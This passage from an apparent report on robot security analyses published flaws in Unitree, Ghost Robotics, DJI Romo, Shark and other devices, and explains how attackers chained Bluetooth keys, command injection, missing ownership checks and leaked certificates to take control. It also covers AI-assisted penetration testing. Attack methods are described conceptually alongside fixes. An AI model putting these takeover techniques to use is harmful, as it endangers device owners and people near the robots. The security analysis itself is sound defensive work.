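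That is why the NSA singled out firmware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that these algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" and reports that buyers may end up replacing hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's advice, including buying equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. A robot maker could follow the same advice at the design stage. It could also have the robot check two signatures that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. SLH-DSA, a standard signature scheme built on hash functions, would pair well with ML-DSA because the lattice attack does not affect it.

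A humanoid or a robot vacuum has room for these larger keys and signatures, but some small radio devices do not. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve one. Preuß Mattsson, in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, warns that the new schemes are too large to use in very constrained radio systems, and that banning elliptic curves without a workable replacement would probably push makers towards symmetric keys shared by a group of devices. Shared keys would make a sensor network safer from quantum computers, but an attacker who opened one sensor could expose the entire group.

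## Bench tests of single robots

In a bench test, researchers buy a robot and try to take control of it on their own premises. They can open the case, copy the software, turn the phone app back into readable code and record everything the robot transmits, for as long as they like. Much of this work concerns Unitree, a company in Hangzhou that makes four-legged robots and, more recently, humanoids. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches attributes this to the robots being available and affordable. A long list of Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that its robots are less secure than expensive ones, which few outsiders get to examine.

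Researchers usually register a flaw in a public catalogue under a number that begins with CVE, and somebody scores its severity from 0 to 10. The score combines how easy the flaw is to use with how much damage it allows, but does not measure how often anyone uses the flaw.

### One Bluetooth key for four models

A new robot lacks the owner's Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone has to send it, usually over Bluetooth. The robot must accept that message from a device it has never connected to. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in how Unitree's robots handled this step. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, also credits Konstantin Severov.

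The robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages and checked who was sending them, but both protections depended on a single key. Unitree had stored the same key in the four-legged Go2 and B2 and in the humanoid G1 and H1. A phone passed the check by encrypting a fixed word with that key, which Makris had posted on X two months earlier. The key was a fleet-wide secret like the one in the previous section's calculation, except that attackers no longer had to extract it.

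Once past the check, a sender could set the network name and password. The robot passed both to a script that ran with root access and did not separate text from commands, so a "password" could contain commands that the robot would run. AHA! points out that a proper login would have stopped strangers from doing this, but any legitimate user could still have given themselves root access.

The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that root access would also let an attacker hide software in the startup routine, copy data out and block later firmware installations, and would let an infected robot search for and infect others in Bluetooth range.

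The evidence is also uneven across the four models. AHA! lists tested firmware for the Go2 (1.0.19 to 1.1.8) and the G1 (1.30 to 1.4.4), and states that every H1 and B2 with current firmware has the flaw too. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, keeps a record titled *CVE-2025-35027* that gives the H1 the same upper firmware limit as the G1, and the B2 the same as the Go2. The matching limits suggest that somebody inferred the H1 and B2 entries from the shared setup software. The inference is probably right, but it is weaker evidence than a test.

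The severity score has a similar weakness. At 7.3, it looks moderate for a flaw that gives complete control, because it is calculated for an attacker who already has a valid login. The worthless login check has its own CVE number, and scoring the two flaws separately understates what an attacker can do with both.

Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not address this flaw. The following May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported on an investigation in which Benn Jordan made a Unitree robot dog run commands through the Wi-Fi password.

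### A cloud service that gave out robots' keys

In the G1 firmware that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme examined in 2026, by contrast, each robot had its own key. He spent about three months on the G1 EDU, a version that Unitree lists separately from the ordinary G1, and published the results on 27 August under the name UniBLEed.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the write-up on how the key was supposed to stay private. Any nearby device could ask the robot for its key over Bluetooth without pairing, but the robot sent the key encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. The owner's app forwarded the encrypted key to the cloud and got back the decrypted one. Laflamme thought the design was safe in theory.

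However, the cloud checked only that the request came from a logged-in Unitree account, not that the account owned the robot. Accounts were free, so anyone within Bluetooth range of a G1 EDU could obtain its key. This is the same flaw as in the case of Ana and Ben, except that the server gave out a credential instead of relaying a single command.

Giving each robot its own key helped somewhat, even though a request to a website was enough to get a key. An attacker had to be near each robot to collect its encrypted key, so extracting one key no longer exposed every robot in the world.

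With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. The robot's Bluetooth software accepted more data than it had reserved space for, so the excess could overwrite neighbouring memory. He then used this error to get root access to the computer that runs the motors, camera and speakers. The robot loads its programs at unpredictable places in memory to hinder such attacks, so he needed another flaw to locate the Bluetooth software.

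That other flaw, CVE-2026-76639, was enough on its own to take over the robot. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, notes that an attacker can reach it through a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi network. The G1's chat assistant accepted uploaded files and saved them under any name and location the sender chose. A second program ran files from a particular folder with root access. The assistant was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own right to write to that folder for a sender who had no such right. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* adds that the bridge to the robot's internal messages required no login.

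VulnCheck, a security company that registers flaws, scores this route at 8.7. It scores the Bluetooth chain at 7.7 in its advisory, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, because that attack is more complex.

The Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) ("Bugs in Unitree G1 EDU robots allow root access") reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, although his title claims root access on "Any Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Within Bluetooth Range". The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the flaws on other Unitree models.

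Laflamme also programmed a compromised G1 to attack the next one in Bluetooth range, and tried this on two robots in one room. He warned that an intruder could disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). This warning follows from having root access rather than from an observed collision.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published, which stopped the attack as he had built it. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. The memory error was in the robots and needed new firmware. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 2026) reported that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it apparently blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked.

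Accounts of his reward differ. According to the August write-up, which Paganini quotes, Unitree paid him $5,000 on 6 August, made up of $4,000 for the Bluetooth chain and $1,000 for the chat assistant. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts the total at $6,700. A later payment of $1,700 would explain the difference, but neither account mentions one.

Qu, Xu and Xiao had already reached similar results by their own methods. Their talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, given at a Chaos Computer Club event in December 2025, described breaking into Unitree robots through Bluetooth, a long-range radio link, the video connection and the cloud. The agreement makes it less likely that the weaknesses are limited to one researcher's robots.

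### Control channels without a login

Designers often assume that anything able to send a message on a robot's internal network belongs there. Unitree's Go2 sends its internal messages over DDS, the standard ROS 2 normally uses.

Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and Ruikai Peng bought a Go2 and found a way to take it over two days after it arrived on 24 October 2025. An online community of Unitree owners had published a method for loading firmware 1.1.7, which allowed Laflamme and Peng to use UniPwn to get into the robot and study it.

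The Go2 lets owners write small programs for it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) records that the internal channel delivering those programs had neither authentication nor authorization, and scores the flaw at 8.0. Someone on the same network could send the robot a program, which it would save and run with root access. In the demonstration, pressing a particular button combination on the handheld controller started the program, so an attacker could plant the code in advance but needed the operator to trigger it. The code stayed on the robot and could be run again with the same buttons.

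Laflamme and Peng tested only one robot, but Unitree's security team reproduced the attack on firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 of the EDU version. This is stronger evidence than tests of several more robots on the same bench, because the manufacturer had an incentive to find that the attack failed. The attack failed on the consumer edition of 1.1.11 because Unitree had hidden the internal channels, but the researchers found another way in through the phone app's database the same day.

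Laflamme expects the flaw to remain in the EDU version because its buyers pay for the ability to program the robot, and closing the channel would remove that feature. The argument has some merit, but it only justifies keeping the channel open to the buyer. A robot could create a key during setup and accept programs only from computers that hold it, which would take a university laboratory a few minutes.

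Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its control app, which INCIBE published in July 2026. The most direct flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page and control system without logging in. They could then watch the cameras, steer the robot and manage its sensors. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that they could also use the emergency stop, which would be dangerous if the robot were on a staircase.

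The other two flaws let an attacker interfere while an operator is already controlling the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026) describes a modified app that can join a live session unnoticed, intercept the video and partly interact with the robot. The system allowed several sessions at once and did not check that each came from a genuine app. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991*, from the US government's flaw database, describes messages between operator and robot that have no cryptographic protection. An attacker on the local network can intercept and alter these messages to cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control.

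An attacker must first get onto the Vision 60's network, so protection depends on how well the Wi-Fi keeps strangers out. A soldier's robot may also have a much more capable adversary nearby than a household vacuum does. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* scores the flaws between 7.7 and 8.7 and reports no solution. An earlier warning, ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), records a flaw in the robot's firmware from the previous October with a score of 9.8, and notes that operators can connect over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi.

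Universal Robots makes factory robot arms that work alongside people. Each arm's controller includes a "dashboard server" through which other computers can load, start and stop programs. A flaw in that server, CVE-2026-8153, let an attacker on the network run operating-system commands on the controller without logging in. CVE-2026-25874 affects LeRobot, an open-source framework from the AI company Hugging Face for training and running robot control models. LeRobot can run the model on a separate, more powerful computer that exchanges data with the robot over the network. The program receiving the data on that computer did not require a login, and it unpacked the data with pickle, a Python format that can execute code hidden inside. An attacker could take over the computer and, through it, choose the actions sent to the robot.

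LeRobot's flaw closely resembles the Go2's flaw in handling Wi-Fi passwords. In both cases, a program accepted input as data and then executed it without establishing who had sent it.

### Updates that anyone could have made

Several of the robots on researchers' benches relied on something weaker than the manufacturer's signature to tell a genuine update from a forged one.

Unitree encrypted its updates, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that an attacker could obtain the key material used to decrypt them. This kind of encryption keeps outsiders from reading an update but is poor proof of its origin, because anyone with the key can also encrypt an altered update, which the robot would then accept. The flaw seems to affect everything Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026.

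The researchers had shown that a forged update would look genuine, but according to the record, there was no publicly documented way to insert one into the update process at the time of publication. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* links to published attack code from Makris, one of the discoverers of UniPwn.

The broken encryption also let outsiders read the firmware and search it for flaws such as the memory error, and this effect may have mattered more so far. According to Paganini, researchers had defeated Unitree's firmware encryption years before UniBLEed, and Laflamme relied on that work and on the decompiled phone app. Unitree lost the secrecy of its design and the authenticity of its updates together because one mechanism protected both.

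The older Go1 robot dog had less protection. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-45467*, it verified updates only with a checksum, a short number computed from the file. A checksum catches accidental damage during a download but doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new checksum to match.

### When an AI system does the testing

These bench tests took skilled people days or months. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested how much of the work an AI system called CAI could do on three consumer robots. CAI started each test with only the robot's product name. It looked for network and radio connections, probed them for weaknesses and wrote working attacks where it could. A human operator oversaw it.

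| Robot | Flaws | Critical or high | Checks missing | What the testers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, lawnmower | 9 | 8 | No login on a debugging service; one broker credential for every mower | Root access to the mower; ability to send commands to any of 267 connected robots |
| Hypershell X, powered exoskeleton for walking | 12 | 12 | No login over Bluetooth; no ownership check on the server | A Bluetooth connection that accepts commands; other owners' email addresses and usage histories |
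| HOBOT S7 Pro, window cleaner | 17 | 10 | No login over Bluetooth; no signature on updates | 16 working commands, including motor control and factory reset |

The tests uncovered 38 flaws in about seven hours. The researchers rated 16 of them critical and 14 high, and most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI.

The count of 38 findings is generous. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading code, without a working attack. They saw one data leak on the window cleaner's cloud platform only once, and they inferred an unlocked debugging port from the chip maker's default settings without testing it. Two more "high" findings concern privacy law. The list also includes the HOBOT app's lack of code scrambling, which at worst removes a layer of design secrecy. Removing these seven leaves 31 and does not affect the central results, such as the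 mower that gives root access to anyone on the local network.

The researchers mostly inferred the physical dangers from the access they had confirmed. They argue that someone within about 70 metres could switch off the window cleaner's suction while it clings to a pane. They had working motor commands, but took the distance from the radio module's datasheet. They also suspected that certain values could reverse a motor setting on the exoskeleton, but did not confirm this with a working attack. The concern is reasonable even without that fault, because the exoskeleton's Bluetooth software offers 177 commands, some of which control the motors strapped to the wearer's legs.

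The study claims that anyone with access to modern AI tools can now do what used to take specialists months, but its evidence about the skill attackers need is less clear. It compares CAI's seven hours with an estimated 33 hours for experts, and acknowledges that these times are approximate and not controlled measurements. In the one human test it mentions, an outside team assessed the exoskeleton in about five hours, far less than months, and got similar results.

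The operators were experts. The authors, who include Laflamme, Peng and several other people who hack robots professionally, guided the process and stepped in when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems. Testing whether the AI system lowers the skill barrier would require giving the same robots to novices with and without it. This experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that experts with an AI system can examine several cheap robots in a day.

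The flaws were also easy to find. Discovering a missing Bluetooth login requires little more than trying to connect, and Hookii's broker still had its default administrator password. Breaking into these three products took little skill even before AI. UniBLEed, which combined steps through an app, a cloud service and a memory error, is a better example of work that used to require an expert, and CAI did nothing comparable here.

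Systems have kept improving since then. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic described testing its Claude models on software with 21 known historical logic bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. Claude found 11 without hints. A server that fails to check ownership has this kind of bug, which older automated tools are bad at finding. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claimed in March that a person with little training can find such flaws in a robot. Their experiment did not test this claim, but it is probably closer to the truth now than it was then.

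Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws, arguing that the system does little to get products repaired. Counts of robot flaws based on the CVE catalogue therefore omit all 38.

### From the bench to the fleet

Testing one robot is enough to show that a takeover is possible. Robots with the same firmware run the same code, so a login missing on one is missing on all the others unless their settings differ. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the robots are secure, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place. UniBLEed, for example, was found in the G1 after other teams had already studied that model closely.

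Bench tests of a few robots give little evidence of how many in use are vulnerable. Laflamme's four G1 EDUs were not a random sample of those in use, and even a random sample of four would set only a loose lower limit. If a share *q* of the fleet were vulnerable, the chance that all four would be is *q*^4, which is below 5% only when *q* is below about 0.47. Four successes out of four would therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a fleet in which fewer than about 47% were vulnerable. It would be more useful to know how many owners have installed newer firmware, which Unitree may be able to learn from its servers but a researcher cannot learn from bench tests.

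The two-robot test of spreading has the same gap. It shows that one G1 can infect another nearby, but not whether an infection would grow. That depends on *R*, the average number of further robots that each infected one reaches. If *R* is 0.2, because most G1s stand alone in a laboratory, an outbreak that begins with one robot infects an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 robots in total. In a warehouse where twenty G1s share a charging area, the same attack code could infect them all.

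Bench conditions also favour the attacker in some ways. The researchers owned the machines, could restart them after every failed attempt and had no guard or suspicious operator to avoid. But attackers need much of that advantage only once, while developing the attack. UniPwn's discoverers had to find the shared key inside a robot, and nobody else had to after Makris posted it. Finding out how often strangers use such flaws requires incident records, which bench tests don't produce.

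## Takeover through databases, phone apps and cloud services

An attacker using the UniBLEed method had to be within Bluetooth range of a G1 to take it over. But a manufacturer's cloud service is already connected to every robot its customers have online. Anyone who gains too much control over that service, or over a database behind it, can command robots on another continent, even if the robots themselves work as designed.

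### One owner's token and 7,000 vacuums

DJI, a Chinese company known mainly for drones, launched its first robot vacuum, the Romo, in Europe in October 2025. The Romo has a camera and a microphone, and it maps the rooms it cleans. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, bought one and wanted to drive it with a PlayStation gamepad. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and built an app to control it. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, when the app connected with the token from his own Romo, about 7,000 vacuums responded to it.

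The token was genuine, so DJI's message broker identified him correctly, but the broker had no rules about which topics each client could subscribe to (DroneXL, 2026). MQTT lets a client subscribe to a whole group of topics with one request. This is useful for a company that monitors its own products, but DJI's broker let any customer do it.

On 10 February 2026, Azdoufal demonstrated the app to a reporter from The Verge. In nine minutes, his laptop in Barcelona listed 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total was over 10,000 devices. The reporter suspected that the AI assistant had invented the robots, so he asked a colleague who had been reviewing a Romo for its serial number. Azdoufal entered the number and correctly reported that the robot was cleaning the living room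 with 80 percent of its battery left. The robot then sent an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

The evidence that Azdoufal could also drive strangers' robots is weaker than the evidence that he could see through their cameras. DJI had restricted remote driving, along with access to the cameras and microphones, before the demonstration, though Azdoufal said he had tested driving earlier with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, who runs technology at a French consulting firm, told The Verge that a read-only version of the app showed him video from his own Romo before he had paired it. DJI also acknowledged that strangers could in theory have watched live video.

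Some retellings went further than The Verge's account. Sims (2026), in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, writes that a 14-digit code let Azdoufal bypass the PIN on any device. According to The Verge, the 14 digits were the serial number of the review unit, and he bypassed the camera PIN only on his own robot.

DJI told The Verge that it had found the problem itself in late January. It said that unauthorised viewing had been extremely rare and that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI said its investigation had found no evidence that anyone misused customer data. Only DJI has the server logs, so nobody outside the company can check either statement. The maker of a robot with an open Bluetooth connection, unlike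 a cloud operator, may have no record of who used the connection.

The case also bears on whether AI tools let people without specialist training take over robots, which the CAI experiment did not test. Azdoufal says he is not a security professional, and he was not looking for a flaw. But he was hardly a novice. He works with AI for a living, and Lichtenberg (2026) calls him a software engineer in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. The hard part was understanding an undocumented protocol, and the AI assistant did much of that. Once his app could use the protocol, there was no further barrier.

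### What the encryption protected

The Romo encrypted its connection to DJI's servers with TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary websites. Azdoufal said he could read everything in plain text, and DJI replied that the robots had never sent data in plain text. Both statements can be true because they refer to different points on the route.

A robot and the broker agree on a key for their connection, and the robot uses it to encrypt a floor plan. Someone listening on the home Wi-Fi or at the internet provider sees only scrambled data. The broker decrypts the floor plan and encrypts a new copy for each subscriber to the topic, using the key for that subscriber's connection. Azdoufal was a subscriber, so his laptop could decrypt the copies of strangers' floor plans that the broker sent him, and stronger encryption of the same kind would not have prevented this.

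Keeping data on the device did not help much either. DroneXL had praised the Romo at launch for storing room maps in the vacuum instead of the cloud, but the colleague's robot still sent out its floor plan when someone else's app requested it. Local storage protects a map from a thief who copies the company's database, but not from a client that the broker allows to request it.

The robot could instead encrypt its video and maps with a key that only the owner's phone holds, so the broker could not decrypt the data it relays. A stranger who subscribed to every topic would then learn little more than which robots were online. Commands would need separate protection, since a robot that encrypts its video may still accept commands from anyone.

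Another vacuum maker's phone app had a flaw in its encrypted connections. GCVE's *ECOVACS HOME mobile app plugins do not properly validate TLS certificates* (2025) describes plugins in the Ecovacs app that did not properly check whether they had connected to the genuine server. An attacker positioned between the phone and the internet, for instance on a shared Wi-Fi network, could pose as the server, read the traffic and take the login token. This would expose only the accounts of people whose traffic the attacker could intercept, whereas on DJI's broker one valid token was enough to reach everyone's robots.

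### The access matrix DJI intended and the one it enforced

Each row of this small matrix is a token, and each column is a robot. Thomas Ricker is the reviewer whose Romo appeared in the demonstration. DJI presumably intended something like this.

| | Azdoufal's Romo | Ricker's Romo |
|---|---|---|
| Azdoufal's token | read status and map, view camera, command | none |
| Ricker's token | none | read status and map, view camera, command |

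Before the first repair, if Azdoufal's account is right, the broker enforced this one.

| | Azdoufal's Romo | Ricker's Romo |
|---|---|---|
| Azdoufal's token | read status and map, view camera, command | read status and map, view camera, command |
| Ricker's token | read status and map, view camera, command | read status and map, view camera, command |

By the time of the demonstration, DJI had stopped users from viewing the cameras of other people's devices or sending those devices commands, but users could still read the devices' status and maps.

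With two robots and one account for each, the mistake gives each account access to the other's robot, which fills two cells of the matrix that should be empty. With 7,000 robots, DJI intended to fill 7,000 of the matrix's 49 million cells, but filled them all. A tester with only one account and its robot won't notice the mistake, because that account is supposed to have access to that robot.

One condition turns the second table back into the first. The broker should allow a request from account *a* concerning robot *r* only if

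owner(*r*) = *a*.

When Azdoufal's app requests Ricker's topic, the broker looks up the owner, finds Ricker, and refuses the request. A request for every topic at once also fails, because it covers robots that Azdoufal does not own. For a household with several users, the broker would check whether *a* is on the robot's list of users instead. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) states that each device should likewise have access only to its own topic.

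The condition has to apply on every server and to every kind of request. DJI released its first fix on 8 February, but two days later some of its servers still didn't have it. That is why thousands of vacuums appeared in the demonstration half an hour after a spokesperson had said the problem was solved. By the next morning, after a second update, Azdoufal's app could not reach any robot, including his own.

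It also depends on an accurate record of who owns what. The flaws in ownership rules that Fang and colleagues reported, described earlier, would let an attacker change the owner in the database and then pass the check. The broker must also be able to tell clients apart. The Hookii mowers all used the same broker credential, so the broker could not distinguish one mower from another, or from an outsider using that credential.

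The cloud key service in UniBLEed lacked the same condition. That condition would not have restrained the manufacturer's own staff, who connect with the company's credentials, and it does not prevent remote access of the kind Yarbo kept to its robot mowers.

### Shark vacuums: keys and targets

Five months after the Romo case, a researcher known as tokay0 disclosed a similar flaw in robot vacuums from SharkNinja, an American appliance maker. These vacuums connect to a broker run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each vacuum has its own certificate, a digital identity document with a matching private key. In the 7,000-robot calculation, this arrangement came out better than a shared key.

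The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) describes how tokay0 opened a vacuum he had bought and copied its certificate through an unprotected debugging connection. SharkNinja's rules for the certificate did not limit it to that vacuum, so he could use it to read and send messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, a group of data centres that Amazon keeps separate from the others.

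Amazon keeps a document in the cloud for each device, called a shadow, which records the device's settings and state. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) describes how a program on Shark vacuums read one entry in the shadow and ran any text it found there as a command with root access. Anyone who could write to another vacuum's shadow could therefore take complete control of that vacuum.

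tokay0 used the first vacuum's certificate to do this to a second one, a different model that he had bought as a target. He watched its camera while the robot drove around. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), the vacuums he tested also stored the home's Wi-Fi password unencrypted.

His article's headline referred to millions of vacuums. The numbers behind it measure different things.

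| Number | What tokay0 observed | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,517,605 | Different serial numbers in one region's messages over 24 hours | One certificate could read messages from all these devices |
| 673,816 | Devices that sent a reply associated with running cloud commands | These devices probably had the program that obeys such commands |
| 2 | Vacuums he owned: one supplied the certificate, the other was the target | A takeover from one model to another works |

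He showed that he could read data on a very large scale and take over one machine. It is reasonable to infer that the 673,816 could be taken over too, since their replies came from the same feature he had used in the attack, but some of those models might have refused his commands for reasons he had no chance to discover. The devices that did not reply are harder to interpret, because they might lack the feature or nothing might have triggered it that day.

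Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the devices replied to a "command probe", whereas The Hacker News describes him as watching traffic. The difference matters to the owners because sending even a harmless command to somebody's vacuum is more intrusive than watching its traffic. Neither article reports that he took over anyone else's machine.

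Nobody outside SharkNinja knows how many certificates could give access to other vacuums. The second vacuum's certificate was properly limited, so its owner could not have used it to reach other people's machines. The vacuum was still vulnerable because it ran commands from its shadow without checking who had put them there. tokay0 said, "It is difficult to estimate the exact number of affected devices."

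It is unclear whether the problem was growing or shrinking, because news reports conflict on the age of the better-protected vacuum's firmware. The Hacker News reports that it was several years newer, and that tokay0 thinks SharkNinja fixed its process for issuing certificates but did not replace the old ones. CyberInsider reports that it was older, which would suggest that SharkNinja introduced the mistake later. The Hacker News's version is more likely, since it includes the researcher's explanation.

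The count of faulty certificates matters less than it might seem, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each certificate has a one-in-a-million chance per year of somebody extracting it. If every certificate worked only for its own vacuum, about 1.5 of the 1,517,605 devices would be exposed in a year. If every certificate worked for the whole region, the chance of at least one getting out would be

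1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,517,605 ≈ 0.78,

and it would expose every vacuum in the region that obeys cloud commands. If only a tenth of the certificates had the fault, the chance would still be about 14% a year. Without an ownership check, a fleet with separate keys has almost the same weakness as one with a fleet-wide secret. In one respect it is worse, because there are many keys to steal and any of the faulty ones will do.

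In Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security company Finite State, traces the takeover to several weaknesses that might each have looked minor: the poorly protected debugging connection, the cloud rules and the dangerous command feature. A team testing only the vacuum would have found that its owner could break into it, which many companies would accept, but the cloud rules made this a problem for other people too.

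SharkNinja could have found those rules without taking a vacuum apart. Amazon sells an auditing service that looks for such rules and rates them critical. The Hacker News also notes that Amazon's rules can refer to "the device that is connecting" instead of a particular serial number. A single rule can therefore apply the ownership condition to millions of vacuums.

The repair was also made on the server. Replacing a faulty rule changes what every certificate that uses it can do, without a firmware update, and SharkNinja announced on 21 July that it had "completely addressed" the flaw. A company can fix a flaw in a shared system for all its customers in an afternoon, whereas Unitree had to wait for owners to install new firmware. Until SharkNinja acted, an owner could protect a vacuum only by disconnecting it from Wi-Fi, which also meant losing the app, the schedule and the maps.

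DJI has since reduced that drawback for its customers. It launched the Romo 2 in September 2026, and *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Campbell, 2026) describes the company's emphasis on protecting data. At the end of October, DJI added a "Local Data Mode" that lets the Romo 2 keep working offline, according to *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026). Someone who misuses the broker cannot reach a vacuum that isn't connected to it.

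Security certifications offer buyers limited reassurance. DJI's post lists three for the original Romo, without dates, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for household devices. Any assessor who approved the product before February 2026 either missed the flaw or did not examine the servers. An assessor who tested a single vacuum would have had no second account to use to find the flaw.

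### Programs stored on a phone

Unitree's Go2 robot dog ran commands from a database on the owner's phone, much as Shark's vacuums ran commands from a stored document. The robot's Android app lets people build routines from ready-made blocks of actions. The app saves each routine in the database as program text and sends it to the robot, which runs it when the owner presses the matching buttons on the controller.

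The Unitree robot ran routines from its phone app with root access and did not check whether anyone had changed them. NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail* describes two ways to exploit this. An attacker with access to the phone could alter a saved routine, so that the owner would unknowingly run the attacker's program by pressing the usual buttons. The altered routine would still be there after the robot restarted. An attacker could also publish a malicious routine in the app's marketplace, where owners share routines, and it would run on every robot whose owner imported and used it.

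The phone route is less worrying than the marketplace. Android normally keeps apps out of each other's files, so the attacker would need control of the phone itself, and someone with that control can probably already steer the robot through the Unitree app. The attack would also give them root access to the robot, which would last after they returned the phone. The marketplace route requires no access to anyone's phone or robot. Like DJI's broker, the marketplace is a shared system, but owners have to choose the malicious item themselves.

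Laflamme and Peng found the flaw on 30 October 2025, when Unitree asked them to repeat their earlier attack on newer firmware. Unitree had hidden the internal channel they had used but had not changed the program that ran the routines, so the underlying fault remained. Unitree's security team reproduced the new attack on 18 November. In February 2026, the company released firmware 1.1.13 and introduced strict checks on scripts that people upload to the marketplace. Laflamme's account of the repair relies on what Unitree's team told him.

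Reviewing uploads should stop crude attacks, but catching a routine that someone alters on the phone after downloading it requires a check on the robot itself.

VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.4 out of 10, which looks low for a route to root access. The scoring formula gives less weight to damage to connected systems than to damage to the flawed system itself. VulnCheck recorded severe damage to connected systems and none to the flawed system, which makes sense if the phone app is the flawed system and the robot is connected to it. An owner might reasonably consider the robot the flawed system instead.

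The general fault is that a program treats stored data as a trustworthy command, although the database usually keeps no proof of who wrote it. A robot that runs such data is another confused deputy, because anyone who can edit the record can command the machine, even though the access matrix doesn't list that right. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied partly on this fault when it used a database password built into Siemens control software.

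To address the fault, a robot maker could have the app sign each routine when the owner saves it, using a key that the phone's secure hardware protects, and have the robot refuse any routine with a missing or incorrect signature. This would expose later changes to the database. It would not make a marketplace routine safe, because a malicious author can sign their own work too.

It would be better to limit what shared routines can do. The robot could accept only a list of known actions and their settings, and reject any other program text. A routine that makes the dog walk in a circle doesn't need root access. A malicious routine restricted to the same list could still make the dog walk somewhere it shouldn't, but it couldn't install software. Unitree could let owners who write their own code turn off the restriction on their own robots.

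### Staff portals and stores of credentials

Ownership checks do little to stop an attacker who logs in as an employee, because staff need access to customers' machines to do their jobs.

Subaru's Starlink service, unrelated to the satellite company, lets owners start, lock and locate their cars from a phone. In *Hacking Subaru* (2025), Curry and Shubham Shah described getting into the web portal that Subaru's employees used to run it. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could reset that employee's password without proving their identity. A second security check ran only in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could remove it.

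Once inside, they could look up customers in the United States, Canada and Japan by details such as a surname and postcode or a number plate. They could start, stop, lock and unlock a customer's car, and see where it had been over the previous year. Curry looked up his mother's car, with her permission, and the pair unlocked a friend's car. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report in November 2024.

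The missing check here was authentication. The portal gave employees these powers on purpose, and it correctly applied its rules to anyone logged in as an employee. Adding the condition owner(*r*) = *a* would have locked out Subaru's support staff. A company in this position has to reduce the permissions in the employee's row instead. For example, it could show location history only for an open support case, or require the driver to approve an unlock request in the app. Either step would also protect customers from a dishonest employee with a genuine login.

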